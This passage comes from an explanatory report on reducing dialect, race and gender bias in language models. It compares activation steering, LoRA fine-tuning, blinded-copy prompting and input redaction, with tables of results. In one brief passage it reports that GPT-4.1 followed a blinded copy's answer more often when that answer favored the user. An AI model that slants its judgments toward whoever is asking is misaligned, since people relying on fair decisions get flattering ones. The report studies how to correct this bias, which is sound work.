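The condition after the bar excludes tweets whose label changed because translation altered their meaning. The calculation also uses only tweets whose back-translations sounded natural to AAE speakers. A perfectly consistent model scores 1. Before steering, scores ranged from 0.525 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.866 for Gemma 3, so the models gave between 13% and 48% of these tweets a different label in SAE.

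The table compares the unchanged models with versions modified by steering or light fine-tuning (a method called LoRA). The last column shows how often a model continued an AAE text in AAE when choosing between continuations in the two dialects.

| Model | cDGI: unchanged / fine-tuned / steered | AAE continuation chosen: unchanged / fine-tuned / steered |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.77 / 0.79 / 0.87 | 39.3% / 45.1% / 58.3% |
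| Phi-3 | 0.74 / 0.76 / 0.78 | 32.6% / 42.7% / 56.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.81 / 0.84 / 0.87 | 29.5% / 41.6% / 50.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 0.59 / 0.59 / 0.64 | 43.8% / 50.9% / 66.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.82 / 0.83 / 0.86 | 42.9% / 51.8% / 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.57 / 0.59 / 0.66 | 41.3% / 53.7% / 65.4% |

Steering did best on both measures for every model, and prompting did worse. Steering had little effect on how the models continued SAE texts, and it changed the models' scores on general knowledge and mathematics by at most 2.5 points. Three AAE speakers compared continuations of 200 texts without knowing which were steered, and judged the steered one a better match for the dialect 73.0% of the time and the unsteered one 9.8% of the time.

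Gemma 3's figures warrant some caution. In the original audit, the unsteered model chose the AAE continuation 63.4% of the time, more often than the steered version did here. The two tests used different samples of tweets, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a 20-point difference in the unsteered model.

Steering pushes the model toward AAE instead of hiding the dialect. This helps when an assistant continues or edits a text that should stay in the user's voice, such as the letter to an aunt. It is less suitable for factual answers, which many AAE speakers prefer in standard English. The study didn't test whether steering makes answers to AAE questions more accurate.

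Van Koevering and Field had less success when they steered Llama 3.2 3B between hedged and direct language. Steering increased hedging, but the text stayed coherent only within a narrow range of settings. They conclude that the model's representation of register is entangled with features it needs to write coherently. Their method may also have contributed. They changed only the layer where a probe best detected register, whereas the AAE study spread the change over four layers chosen for their effect on the output. The models in the AAE study were also at least four times as large.

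Other edits remove a signal instead of adding one. For example, researchers can find the direction along which a model's activations differ between men's and women's résumés, then give every applicant the same value along it. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that instructions against bias failed in realistic hiring settings and that edits to internal representations did better. Their work concerns fairness to job applicants, but the same kind of edit could be used to make a model fairer to its users. This would probably be harder for dialect, because dialect affects how a model processes the whole message.

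### Which method fits which case

The methods differ most in the access they require and in when they incur their costs.

| Method | Access needed | Data and computation | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing cues from the input | Any model, including closed ones | An extra model call for each message | The model itself, but not the user's full message |
| Asking a blinded copy | Any model that the operator can call twice | A redacted prompt and a second answer for each message | The full message in the main conversation |
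| Consistency training on answers | The weights or a fine-tuning service | Matched pairs and a training run, but no added delay later | The full message |
| Training with stripped prompts | The weights or a fine-tuning service | Many graded answers and a training run, but no added delay later | The full message |
| Editing activations | The weights while the model runs | Matched pairs to find the direction, then very little computation | The full message and the original weights |

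An operator that uses a closed model through an interface can't edit the model's activations, but it can remove cues from the input or consult a blinded copy. Christian and Mazor gave GPT-4.1 a tool for sending a redacted prompt to a fresh copy of itself. When they told the model to ignore race and gender, it used the tool only 24% of the time. But when they supplied the copy's answer, the model usually adopted it, and its decisions no longer significantly favored any group.

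The model can still reject the blinded copy's answer. In a test with 60 personal disputes, GPT-4.1 followed that answer 83% of the time when it favored the user and 76% when it didn't. An operator that needs equal treatment should therefore return the copy's answer directly, which amounts to removing the cues from the input.

An operator with access to the model's weights has more options, and the best one depends on the cue. Training on matched pairs suits stated race or gender, provided the training data include cases where race or gender matters. Steering suits tools that edit or continue text in AAE. The evidence for translation is more direct when the goal is accurate answers to questions in AAE, because researchers have measured how translation affects accuracy. An operator can also combine these methods, for example by using middleware to translate questions and a steered model to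 edit letters.

A user acting alone can control only the message and the account's settings. Telling the model to ignore identity is unreliable. This reduced bias far less than deleting the identity cues did in Zhang and colleagues' tests, and telling GPT-4.1 not to favor the user in the disputes made it side against the user. Leaving out an irrelevant detail works better, as long as the user starts a new chat and keeps stored memories out of it.

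Changing a whole writing style is harder. Van Koevering and Field say users could have a model rephrase their prompts, but this would burden people who write in a style more common among women. They consider it unfair to expect users to write more directly, partly because people rarely choose their writing habits consciously.

A user asking about a dispute can use the method from Christian and Mazor's blinded prompts. The user can describe the positions of Person D and Person Q, rather than "my side" and "their side", without saying which person is asking.
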